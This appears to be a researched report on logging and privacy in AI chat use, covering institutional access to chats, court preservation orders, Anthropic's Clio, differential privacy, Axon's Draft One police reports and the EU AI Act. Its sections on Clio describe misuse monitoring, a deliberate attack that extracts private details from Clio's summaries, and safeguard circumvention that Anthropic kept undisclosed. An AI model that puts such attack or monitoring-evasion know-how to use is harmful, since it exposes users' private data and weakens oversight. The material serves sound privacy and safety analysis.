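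A university might feel it has a duty to notice when a student tells ChatGPT that they can't go on. But the compliance tools are mainly for audits and investigations, and a weekly review could find the message five days too late. Scanning every student's chats for signs of distress would produce mostly false alerts, as would searching for harmful agent sessions. Each false alert could lead a stranger to read a private message from a student who was writing a short story or revising for a psychology exam. Students who knew about the scanning might also stop confiding in the chatbot and not turn to anyone else.

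If a friend tells the university that the student is in danger, the university should first contact the student, and possibly the emergency services. Reading the student's recent messages might help if nobody can reach them. Someone trained in student welfare should decide whether to read the messages and be the one who reads them, and the university shouldn't pass them to the staff who handle discipline. The argument from accountability gives little guidance here because the purpose is to help the student, not to account for an event.

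The easiest request to refuse is from a manager who thinks an employee seems distracted and wants to see what the employee asks ChatGPT. There is no event to reconstruct, so the argument fails at its second premise. If the employee's work is poor, the manager can look at the work. The manager doesn't need the employee's message count either, since a low count might mean the employee writes well without help.

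The same permission to read messages could technically serve all three requests, so the institution needs procedures to tell them apart. A request could name the event, the people and the dates, and explain why less detailed records aren't enough. Someone outside the employee's management chain would approve or refuse it. Internal audit could then compare the approvals with the log of key use and ask about any unapproved search. The institution should normally tell the employee afterwards that someone read their chats.

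### Public-records requests

People outside an institution can also obtain officials' chats through public-records requests. In 2025 the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs this way from officials in Everett and Bellingham, two cities in Washington state. Officials had used the chatbot for work such as replying to residents and drafting policy documents.

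The same year, New Scientist magazine used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. His department had refused an earlier request for his whole ChatGPT history because it mixed personal and official use, but granted a narrower request limited to official use.

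That refusal shows the value of a separate work account. If officials keep their private questions elsewhere, nobody has to sort through them to answer a request. The agency still has to remove other people's details. Checking 400 relevant chats from one official, at three minutes each, would take 20 hours. The agency also needs to decide in advance how long to keep such chats, because a request can arrive long after ChatGPT's 30-day log has expired.

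Disclosure is useful because residents can learn whether an official copied a policy from a chatbot or checked its claims. But rough questions can look foolish in print, and officials who expect publication may ask fewer of them. Agencies already face this problem with emails and drafts, and it doesn't justify a general exemption for chatbots.

### Court orders over ChatGPT logs

A court can override a vendor's normal deletion schedule. In the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The order covered consumer accounts, the small-business Team plan and many API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. Its duty to save new logs ended in September 2025, but it still had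 to keep some of those it had already saved.

In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers' lawyers a sample of 20 million consumer conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI argued that almost all of them were irrelevant to the case. In December Wang declined to reconsider the order, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in January 2026.

Removing names and addresses helps, but other details in a conversation can still identify its author. If a user writes "I'm the only midwife on the island", anyone who knows the island could identify them.

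The exemption for Enterprise and Edu gives institutions another reason to worry about driving people to personal accounts. If an employee used a personal account to avoid a manager's attention, a work conversation they deleted could still have been preserved for a lawsuit between other parties. The preservation order wouldn't have applied to conversations in the university's own workspace.

An institution can still face demands in its own lawsuits. It then needs a legal hold, which is an instruction to keep everything that might be relevant to a dispute. Suppose a university sets Claude to delete chats after 30 days without activity, and an important chat was last active on 1 March. Claude will delete it after 31 March. If the university's lawyers learn of the dispute on 20 March, they have 11 days to export the chat, unless the user deletes it first. If they learn of the dispute on 10 April,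 extending the retention period won't bring the chat back.

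## Anthropic's Clio: showing patterns without showing conversations

A university that wants to know whether its staff mainly use Claude for coding, marking or emails needs only a list of topics and a count for each. In December 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, a system in which Claude reads the conversations and analysts see only the topics.

### From conversations to a map

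Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A small Claude model summarises each conversation in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places, contact details and all other proper nouns.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then places a chosen number of centres among them, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats.
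3. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads 50 summaries from each remaining group and 50 from just outside it, then writes a title and description that set the group apart.
5. An AI auditor scores each description from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). Clio removes descriptions that contain private information.
6. Claude sorts the groups under broader headings, and those under broader ones still.

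In one public set of chats, someone asked for a caption for a video about small-business marketing. Clio put the request in a group about social media captions, which it filed under digital marketing. An analyst can start with the broadest headings on Clio's map, zoom in, and colour the map to show which topics are growing. Nobody has to choose the topics in advance, so the map can reveal uses that administrators hadn't thought to count.

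Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio costs about $49, by the paper's estimate. A university could afford that, but it would have to build its own version from the published prompts, because the paper's usage figures leave out business accounts.

### Published tests of accuracy and privacy

To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio put 94% of them under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. Reviewers who checked real conversations found that about 3% of those in each group didn't clearly belong there.

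The AI auditor checked a sample of 5,000 real conversations for private information. It found some in about 10% of the conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The auditor had scored 98% on a test set of 1,237 examples, so it could have missed a few leaks. These results are good evidence that Clio rarely reveals private details by accident, but the researchers didn't test whether someone could extract them deliberately.

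### What Anthropic has used it for, and who sees the results

Anthropic published usage data by task with its September 2025 Economic Index report. In 2026 it reported on about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, again using privacy-preserving analysis, and let outside researchers design their own studies. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, the Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of the conversations it studied.

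Some of the topics violated Anthropic's rules. The company gave the researchers most of these topics but withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. Its Safeguards team receives such findings as totals.

Access depends on the purpose. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* distinguishes the research version from a version for safety work.

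| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers | Descriptions and counts for groups above the minimum size |
| Outside researchers | The same, after Anthropic's staff have checked every description |
| A small number of authorised safety staff | Groups of any size, with links to accounts |
| Designated Trust and Safety reviewers | Conversations flagged for breaking the rules |

Anthropic warns in its appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that the descriptions tend to make conversations sound worse than they are, so ordinary legal guidance may be labeled "uncredentialed legal advice". If Claude is asked to find a problem in every conversation, it will report one every time. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups, so a topic's count may rise from 80 conversations to 120 without any real growth. Administrators should use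 the map to discover what to count, and use fixed categories for their monthly charts.

### Why removing names is not enough

One unusual detail, such as being the only midwife on an island, can identify somebody, but so can several ordinary ones together. At a university with 3,000 staff in 40 departments of equal size, a summary that says the user is a historian narrows the possibilities to 75 people. If it adds that the user is over 60, as a tenth of staff are, seven or eight people remain. If it also says that the user works part-time, as 15% of staff do, probably only one remains. A colleague could then learn that this person asked about retiring because of an illness.

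Telling a model to omit such details doesn't reliably work. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran their own copy of Clio on 100 invented medical chats. With Claude models, 53% of the summaries still revealed the patient's gender and 22% revealed the patient's age.

### Minimum group sizes and differencing

Workplace dashboards also hide figures for small groups. Microsoft's Copilot Dashboard, which charts how employees use its AI assistant, shows a group's figures only if the group meets a minimum size. The default is 10 licensed employees, according to Microsoft, and Microsoft's *Customize Viva Insights privacy settings* explains that administrators can change it. Figures for the whole organisation have had no minimum since a change that Microsoft (2024) announced.

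A minimum group size doesn't prevent differencing, which means subtracting one published figure from another. For example, an office dashboard with a minimum of five shows that ten people averaged 42 chats each in September. One of them then leaves, and the dashboard recalculates September's average for the other nine as 38. Anyone who saw both averages can subtract the new total of 342 chats from the old total of 420 and learn that the person who left had 78.

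- Total for ten people: 10 × 42 = 420
- Total for nine people: 9 × 38 = 342
- The person who left: 420 − 342 = 78

Rounding both averages to whole numbers gives little protection, because the person's figure can still be narrowed to between 69 and 86. Raising the minimum to ten would hide the second average, but the same subtraction would work when a team shrank from eleven to ten.

Totals can reveal one person's figure even if nobody leaves. For example, a company might have teams of 30 and 25 people, plus a managing director who belongs to neither. If the dashboard shows the company's total and both teams' totals, anyone can work out the director's figure by subtraction. The company could prevent this by also hiding one team's total.

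Percentages can also expose a single conversation. In Anthropic's example, if 100 conversations are reported as 70% low in frustration and 29% medium, readers can infer that the remaining one was high. Anthropic treats this as a privacy violation only if it helps reveal something about an identifiable person or organisation.

Minimums also fail when everyone in a group did the same thing. If all 12 members of a team asked about redundancy pay, a count of 12 exposes them all.

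### Extracting details from the summaries

Annamalai and colleagues showed that Clio's informal privacy protections can all fail at once, although its design assumes they won't. In their tests, an attacker who already knew a few facts about somebody and could add conversations to the data sometimes got that person's illness to appear in a group description. With Claude models and 1,000 other chats, a cautious attacker learned the illness in 26% of cases and was never wrong. With 100,000 chats, the figure fell to 2%. They also found that automated privacy checks missed major leaks.

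Anthropic considers such an attack impractical against its own data because it samples randomly from a very large number of conversations and announces the dates only afterwards. It also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks with the 2026 pilot's results, and they couldn't identify any users. But they linked one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially.

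Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider an attacker with inside knowledge of a study, such as one of the researchers or an acquaintance. They want a mathematical guarantee instead of a judgement about what is practical.

Anthropic's argument seems reasonable for a random sample of Claude's enormous traffic, but it wouldn't apply to a university that ran a similar system on its own chats. Staff would probably know when the system runs, it might process every conversation, and a department might have only 1,000 of them. The university could at least plant invented identifying details in test chats and search the results for them, as *CanaryBench* (2026) does, though finding none wouldn't rule out a deliberate attack.

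### Differential privacy

Differential privacy provides such a guarantee. The publisher adds enough random noise to a figure that one person's data can't change the probability of any result by much.

Suppose a dashboard counts the people in a department who asked a chatbot about sick leave. A colleague knows that six people did and wants to know whether a seventh did too. The true count is therefore 6 or 7, but the dashboard adds noise before showing it.

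| Noise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 |
| +1 or −1 | 1/6 each |
| +2 or −2 | 1/12 each |
| Each further step | Half the previous probability |

The dashboard shows 7 with a probability of 1/3 if the seventh person asked and 1/6 if they didn't. Whatever number appears, it is twice as likely in one case as in the other, so a colleague who thought the chances were even can end up at most two-thirds sure either way.

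The general definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record. For any set of possible results E, the probability of getting a result in E from D must be at most e^ε times the probability from D′, plus δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. In the example, e^ε is 2, so ε is about 0.69, and δ is zero.

The noise matters most for small groups. In the example, the published count is within 2 of the truth five times out of six, but an error of 2 is large for a count of 7 and negligible for a count of 7,000. Averages need more noise than counts because one person can change a total by more than one. If the university counts at most 100 chats a month per person, the same ε produces a typical error of about 144 in the total. This changes the average by about 14 chats per person in a team of ten, but by 0.14 in a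 workforce of 1,000.

Each additional release of the same data weakens the guarantee. If the dashboard shows the same count again with fresh noise, the factor of 2 becomes 4, and after ten releases it is 1,024. An institution therefore needs a privacy budget, which is a limit on the total ε across all releases of the same data.

### Clio-like maps with a guarantee

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Clio with differential privacy. This version adds noise when it forms the groups, estimates their sizes and counts keywords from a fixed list. A model then writes each group's description from the most common keywords, without seeing any conversations.

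As the researchers tightened the guarantee's privacy settings, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300, and the share of topics that matched those from a version without noise fell from 72% to 8%. Even the strictest setting wasn't very strict. Its separate parts add up to an ε of about 5, which allows a factor of nearly 150 where the sick-leave example allowed 2. This is a limit on the worst case, so the actual leak may be much smaller.

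*Urania* also protects individual conversations rather than people, so an employee who discussed the same illness in 50 chats would get much less protection than one who mentioned it once.

*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) skips the step that caused much of the damage, which was grouping summaries by their numbers. It counts keywords, adds noise, discards the rare ones and asks a model to propose topics from the rest. It did better than *Urania* overall, especially under strict settings, because extra noise mostly makes the topics broader. If no keywords survive, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge, so an administrator could see a plausible list of topics that didn't come from the staff's chats.

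These guarantees cover what an institution publishes, but its own staff might still be able to read the original data. In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) describe a system Google uses to address this. A model summarises people's data inside secure hardware, which releases only differentially private totals. Outsiders can check which software is allowed to process the data. The system doesn't yet prevent leaks through indirect clues such as processing time.

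### The conflict with detecting rare events

Differential privacy limits how well a dashboard can detect one person's misuse. With the factor of 2 from the sick-leave example, an alarm that goes off 1% of the time when nobody misuses the chatbot can go off at most 2% of the time when one conversation involves misuse. Better software can't raise this limit, because an alarm that responded strongly to one conversation would reveal that conversation.

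Minimum group sizes have a similar effect. If three employees use a chatbot to forge references, their chats will disappear or end up in a large group about writing letters. The minimum can also hide people who need help. Six blind employees whose screen readers can't handle the chatbot's tables would fall below a minimum of ten, and the overall satisfaction score would hardly change.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't find an isolated case of extreme misuse. For its safety work, Anthropic therefore turns off the minimum group sizes and the privacy auditor. This version found a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to produce search-engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, so the evidence was in the links between accounts. Anthropic doesn't automatically punish users based on Clio's groups.

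AI companies face the same conflict with their business customers. Anthropic requires customers who use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI wants to detect misuse without keeping readable data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) notes that some serious risks are visible only across several interactions. The company's new system, Private Safety Processing, looks for such patterns and sends OpenAI a signal about the type of activity. CDO Magazine reports that OpenAI's staff can't read the content even when the system flags it. There is an exception for images that appear to show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep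 zero data retention*.

A hospital might prefer OpenAI's approach because it keeps patients' data from the vendor. But either a criminal or the hospital's own security testers could trigger a signal about a possible cyberattack. OpenAI's staff can't read the chats to find out which, so the hospital would need somebody who can investigate.

Institutions can also separate the two purposes. Most administrators would see only totals for large groups, while a small team would search for the serious harms on a short, published list, with no minimum group size. That team would have to deal with false alarms, and staff should know that the team exists.

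### When a pattern justifies opening conversations

During a take-home exam, a university's map shows a new group of 60 conversations from 45 accounts about one of the exam questions. The university should check whether the lecturer allowed students to use AI before it looks up the accounts. If the lecturer did, it would have no need to identify them.

If the lecturer didn't, a reviewer could read ten of the conversations, chosen at random, with names removed. If they show students asking for help with lecture notes, the reviewer should stop. If most of them contain the exam question and a request for an essay, the reviewer could read the other 50, still without names. The university would then identify only the students whose chats appear to break the rules.

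As with a request to read a named person's chats, less intrusive checks should come first. The pattern should also suggest a breach of a written rule or a risk of serious harm, and the likely harm should be serious enough to justify reading innocent people's chats. An interest in job hunting, trade unions or an illness is never a good enough reason to read them, however unusual it looks on the map.

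The analyst who found the pattern shouldn't approve the search, because people tend to believe in their own discoveries. A privacy officer could approve the sample without names. Revealing names should need the same outside approval as a request to read a named person's chats. If somebody's life may be in danger, the search can go ahead without prior approval, and the privacy officer should review it the next working day.

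The university should record why it opened each set of conversations, how many it read and what it found. If most searches find nothing wrong, the privacy officer should require stronger evidence before approving another.

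## Axon's Draft One: audit trails for police reports written with AI

Someone accused of a crime may need to see the exact words an AI system wrote, but a tool like Clio is designed to hide those words from readers. Draft One writes the first draft of a police report from body-camera audio. Axon Enterprise, which also makes Tasers and body cameras, launched it in April 2024. By July 2026, 600 American police departments were using it and it had contributed to 600,000 reports, according to company figures in DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu*. For most of that time, departments had no way to keep the first draft.

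### From audio to a signed report

When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and software transcribes it. Five minutes later, the officer can request a draft. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer chooses the recordings, enters the type of incident, the charge level and whether there was an arrest, and picks a length of up to 800 words. The officer can also dictate or type extra details. A version of the model behind ChatGPT then writes the draft. Axon's product manager told Fortune (2024) that the company had turned down the model's "creativity dial" to make it stick to the facts.

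The model works from the transcript, not the video, so it can't describe a bruise or a gesture that nobody mentioned aloud. It leaves bracketed placeholders where it lacks information. It can also misstate what people said. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an officer catching such an error in an Australian test on a past case. The draft said that a person with a hidden firearm had threatened a woman's life, but on the recording the woman said there had been no threats.

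Before using the text, the officer must deal with every placeholder and type their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report and would testify to its accuracy. Departments can add two more checks. One inserts absurd sentences that the officer must delete, such as one about a spy network run by squirrels. The other requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Unless a department changes the settings, Draft One won't write reports about felonies or arrests.

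### What Draft One keeps

| Record | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who requested a draft, and from which recordings | Kept | Kept |
| The officer's signature and the statement they signed | Kept | Kept |
| Changes to the department's settings | Kept | Kept |
| The first draft | Not kept | Kept if the department turns this on |
| The officer's successive edits | Not kept | Not kept |
| Details the officer dictated before the AI wrote the draft | Only the fact that the officer dictated something | The same |

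In departments that use another company's records system, the draft existed only in the officer's browser tab and was lost when the officer closed it. In response to new laws, Axon scheduled a December 2025 release for an option to keep first drafts. The option is off by default, which Axon says gives departments time to update their policies. That is a fair reason for a delay, but a department that never turns the option on will keep losing its drafts.

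Departments also have to choose when to delete the drafts. One setting deletes a draft when the department deletes the recordings it was based on. If a department keeps its reports longer than its recordings, this setting will delete the draft while the report is still in use. Axon warns these departments to leave the setting off.

### What EFF found

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is an American digital-rights group that opposes the use of AI to write police reports. EFF (2025) used public-records requests to obtain police reports, emails, purchasing documents, policies and software settings. It also studied Axon's manuals and marketing.

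In a recorded discussion, Axon's product manager said the company didn't store first drafts "by design" because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

EFF also found that some departments couldn't list their AI-assisted reports, much as the Department of Veterans Affairs couldn't identify its AI-assisted medical records. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said such reports were "not searchable". The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required every AI-assisted report to include a disclosure sentence, so it could search for "Draft One". It found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

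An Axon representative first told police in Frederick, Colorado, to go through each user's log, then mentioned that the company tracked AI-assisted reports internally, and sent the data. Axon could therefore count the department's AI-assisted reports more easily than the department could.

EFF's conclusion that departments couldn't export a list of the officers who had used Draft One seems too strong. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2025), dated two months before EFF published, describes how to export all users' activity as a spreadsheet and filter it for Draft One. But the spreadsheet identified recordings, not reports, and covered only one of Axon's products. Axon has since added a dedicated usage report that covers the other products too.

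In Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon replied that Draft One mirrors ordinary police practice, in which departments save only the final, approved report. Another Axon executive had compared it to a word processor, since nobody expects officers to save every draft they type. The comparison fails because the final text of a Draft One report isn't enough to show who is responsible for each sentence, as it is when an officer has written every version.

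### California's SB 524

California's SB 524 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Aleshire & Wynder's *SB 524*, a law firm's note. It covers state and local police agencies whose software drafts reports from camera recordings or from an officer's dictation. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 524*, has four main requirements:

1. **Disclosure.** The report must name each AI program and state that "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."
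2. **Signature.** The officer must verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true.
3. **First draft.** The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The law defines this as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence".
4. **Audit trail.** For the same period, the agency must keep a record of who used the AI and which recordings it drew on, if any.

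The law also limits what vendors can do with police data, although they may still use it to improve their systems.

The law requires little information in the audit trail. A July 2025 version of the bill, in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), would also have required the trail to identify anyone who changed a report, but legislators later dropped this requirement. The trail doesn't have to include the software version either.

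The law also doesn't specify how anyone will check that agencies comply. An auditor could start by comparing the number of signed AI-assisted reports with the number of saved first drafts. If an agency's officers signed 1,000 such reports between January and June and it has 640 first drafts, at least 360 are missing. The settings log would show whether the agency turned on retention late. The auditor should also test what happens when an officer discards a draft, adds details and generates another, because the law requires the agency to keep the first draft.

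Utah legislators considered a bill in 2025 that, according to EFF, required disclosure. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses to accept any police narrative written with AI.

### One sentence, two histories

Suppose a shop assistant falls during an argument with a customer named Reed. On the recording, Reed tells Officer Lane, "I put my hand out and he fell." The signed report reads, "Reed stated that he pushed the assistant." A prosecutor who reads only the report would take this as a confession to assault.

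The AI may have written that Reed put a hand out, and Lane changed it to "pushed". Or the AI may have written "pushed", and Lane signed the report without noticing. The final report and the audit trail would be identical in both cases. The recording is the best evidence of what Reed said, but only the first draft can show whether the AI or Lane changed it.

| Reader | Without the first draft | With the first draft |
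|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Can find the error by checking the recording | Can tell whether to speak to Lane about the change or search other drafts for the same mistake |
| Defence lawyer | Can show that the report is wrong, but Lane can blame the software | Can ask Lane either why they chose "pushed" or why they signed without checking |
| Researcher | Can count AI-assisted reports | Can measure how often officers correct the AI, and whether their changes tend to hurt defendants |

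A third possibility is that Lane might have dictated "he pushed the assistant" as an extra detail before the AI wrote anything. The log would show that Lane dictated something, but Axon doesn't store the words, so the first draft would make the software look responsible for Lane's mistake. Axon should keep the dictated words with the draft. Otherwise, a researcher could blame the AI for errors that officers introduced.

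### Measuring what officers change

Officers can satisfy Axon's minimum-change setting without correcting anything, so meeting it doesn't show that they reviewed the draft. Moving words and filling in placeholders both count as changes. In a 400-word draft with a 10% minimum, an officer who fills four placeholders with ten words each meets the requirement. As with edits to AI-drafted medical notes, the percentage also hides small changes that matter, such as Lane's change from "put his hand out" to "pushed".

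A supervisor would learn more by comparing the draft, the final report and the recording for a random sample of cases. At 15 minutes each, 50 cases a month would take 12.5 hours. The supervisor could sort the changes into three types: added details that the officer saw, corrections of the AI's mistakes, and changes to what somebody said. The last type deserves the closest attention, since changing a person's statement can turn an explanation into a confession. A dashboard could chart each type by month and list the reports whose final wording contradicts the recording.

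### Whether to keep the drafts

The California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored SB 524, argued that prosecutors usually rely almost entirely on police reports when they file charges. If the AI invents a threat, a person could be in jail before anyone listens to the recording. With the first drafts, a department can test both the software and the officers who are supposed to correct its errors.

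The Peace Officers Research Association of California, which represents police officers, objected to the cost. It also warned that defence lawyers would use disclosure to cast doubt on accurate reports, and that a record-keeping mistake could look like misconduct.

Storage costs little. An 800-word draft is about 5 kilobytes, so 600,000 drafts would fit in 3 gigabytes. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 524* (2025) cites an estimate that compliance could cost more than $150,000 in total for about 600 agencies. At $150,000, that is about $250 each. Staff time could cost more, because somebody has to find drafts, remove private details and answer lawyers' questions. Still, the final law requires agencies to keep only the first draft.

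Privacy is a better objection, because a draft may include a bystander's illness or a victim's address that the officer rightly removed. It may also contain a false accusation. The Assembly committee heard about a medical AI tool that described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user because the patient had mentioned pine needles. If police software made such a mistake, the department would have to store the original draft for years after the officer had corrected the report.

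Drafts can mislead readers too. When an officer corrects an error the software made, a lawyer might present the correction as proof that the officer changed their story. SB 524 guards against this by stating that a draft is not the officer's statement, and Axon labels stored drafts as AI-generated.

These are good reasons to restrict access to the drafts, but not to destroy them. Departments already store body-camera recordings, which are usually far more intrusive. If officers correct the AI carefully, the drafts will be evidence in their favour.

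### Who should see them

SB 524 doesn't specify who may read the stored drafts, so defendants will have to rely on the usual rules about sharing evidence. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that police reports shape decisions about detention and plea bargains long before a trial. A defendant who receives the draft only at trial may already have spent months in jail, and one who pleads guilty may never receive it. Prosecutors should therefore send the defence the draft, the audit trail and the recording along with the report. If the two sides disagree about removing private details, a judge could read the full draft and decide.

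Axon's permissions are too broad within the department because the same permission lets someone both see how often officers use Draft One and download the full text of stored drafts. A budget analyst needs only the usage counts. Until Axon separates the two, a department could give the permission to a few people and send everyone else a monthly summary. Axon logs each time someone downloads a draft, so internal affairs could check for unexplained downloads. Researchers could work with drafts paired with their reports after staff remove the names.

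### Whether it saves time

Axon's launch announcement quoted a sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, who said Draft One had cut report-writing time by 82%. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of claim in a randomised trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire. They assigned 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then measured the time between opening and submitting each of 755 reports.

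They found no significant difference. In their main analysis, reports by officers with the AI took 30 minutes less on average, but a few extremely long reports made this estimate too imprecise to be of much use, with a 95% confidence interval from 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost. An analysis that reduced the influence of those reports gave a much more precise estimate, a saving of about 2%, with a range from 20% faster to 20% slower. That rules out a saving anywhere near the 82% in Manchester. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant effect.

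One explanation is that the narrative is only part of a report. Officers also have to enter details of every witness and piece of evidence, and Draft One didn't do this for them. A department where officers write long narratives and fill in few forms might save more time.

Timestamps are a more reliable measure of time saved than officers' impressions. *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a survey after the trial, 48% of the officers who had used the tool said it saved them time. Axon estimates from customer surveys that the tool has saved 300,000 hours, or 30 minutes per report. But for Manchester reports that took less than four hours, the trial's 95% range was from 6 minutes saved to 10 minutes lost.

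### Whether the reports are better

Axon says its own double-blind study found Draft One's reports equal to or better than officers' reports on completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence, a list that does not include accuracy.

A later experiment by Adams and other researchers did include it. They gave 80 reports from the Manchester trial to 92 experienced police supervisors without telling them which ones involved AI. According to the ACLU, a civil-liberties group that opposes the technology, officers had used Draft One for 20 of the reports. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. The researchers found no reliable difference in overall quality.

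The accuracy result is more a warning than a firm conclusion. Its p-value was 0.038, and the supervisors rated several qualities, which raises the risk of a false positive. They also rated how accurate the reports seemed, which could differ from how well the reports matched the recordings.

The supervisors did no better than chance at identifying which reports involved AI, so a department can't rely on them to notice undisclosed use. They also rated AI-assisted reports as less complete, but approved them at the same rate as the others, about 22%.

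Phoenix police are testing Draft One until 31 December 2026. Every draft contains a deliberate error, according to ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026), and the department will track measures including overtime, response times, arrests and the time officers spend on reports. ABC15 lists no measure of accuracy. If Phoenix keeps the first drafts, it could compare 100 of them with the signed reports and recordings before deciding whether to expand the programme.

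## The EU AI Act and data-protection law: which logs must be kept and who may see them

California's SB 524 covers only police reports. The European Union's AI Act requires logs from a much wider range of systems, including tools used to rank job applicants, assess claims for public benefits or decide university admissions. Most of these requirements don't apply yet, but Europe's data-protection law already limits what the same logs can contain and how long anyone can keep them.

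### Who owes which duty

The Act's logging duties cover "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and Annex I covers products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify for an exception, but one that scores applicants wouldn't, because the exception excludes systems that profile people.

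The Act divides duties between the provider, which puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If a German manufacturer buys a tool that scores job applicants, the vendor is the provider and the manufacturer is the deployer.

| Duty | Vendor | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Build a tool that records events automatically | None |
| Retention (Articles 19 and 26) | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | The same |
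| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Design the tool so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign competent, trained people with the authority to do so |
| Monitoring (Articles 72 and 26) | Collect and analyse performance data under a written plan | Monitor the tool and suspend it if it may present a risk |
| Serious incidents (Articles 73 and 26) | Report to the authority and investigate | Immediately tell the vendor, then the authority |
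| Authorities' access (Articles 21, 74 and 26) | Hand over logs and documents on request | Cooperate |

If an employer's staff start using a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, they give the chatbot a high-risk purpose, and the employer becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, even though it did not build the system.

The Act's logging duty is vague. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, which reproduces the law, logs must help people identify risks and major changes, monitor the system after release, and monitor its operation. The Act lists minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Vendors of other systems, such as recruitment tools, must decide which fields to log.

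The retention duty covers only logs under a party's control. If the vendor hosts the tool and the employer sees only scores, the employer may have few logs to keep. The contract should specify who stores which logs and how the employer can obtain them.

Incident reports have short deadlines. Suppose the employer discovers on 3 March that the tool has been rejecting people because they are over 50. This could breach EU equality law, which would make it a serious incident. The vendor must report the incident as soon as it finds a likely link to the tool. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the final deadline as 15 days after the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. If that period starts when the employer discovers the problem, the report is due by 18 March, and a week's delay in telling the vendor would use up almost half the time.

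The reporting deadline is ten days if somebody dies and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means harm to people in several EU countries. The vendor can send an incomplete report first. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the tool in a way that could obscure the cause, so it would be wise to pause automatic deletion of the relevant logs too.

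National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can demand logs and documents. Since a July 2026 amendment, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights get documents under the Act through the market surveillance authorities. The material has to be machine-readable, so an employer should check that it can export its logs as well as view them. The Act doesn't specify which of the employer's own staff can open the logs.

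### When the duties start

That amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed most of the duties in the table.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The articles on monitoring after release and incident reports formally began to apply |
| 2 September 2027 | The Commission must have published guidance and a template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Logging, retention and oversight duties start for Annex III uses, such as recruitment |
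| 2 August 2028 | The same duties start for regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The provisions in the first row have little practical effect so far. The amendment didn't postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, but those articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define such systems start later. An authority therefore probably could not enforce the articles against a recruitment tool before December 2027.

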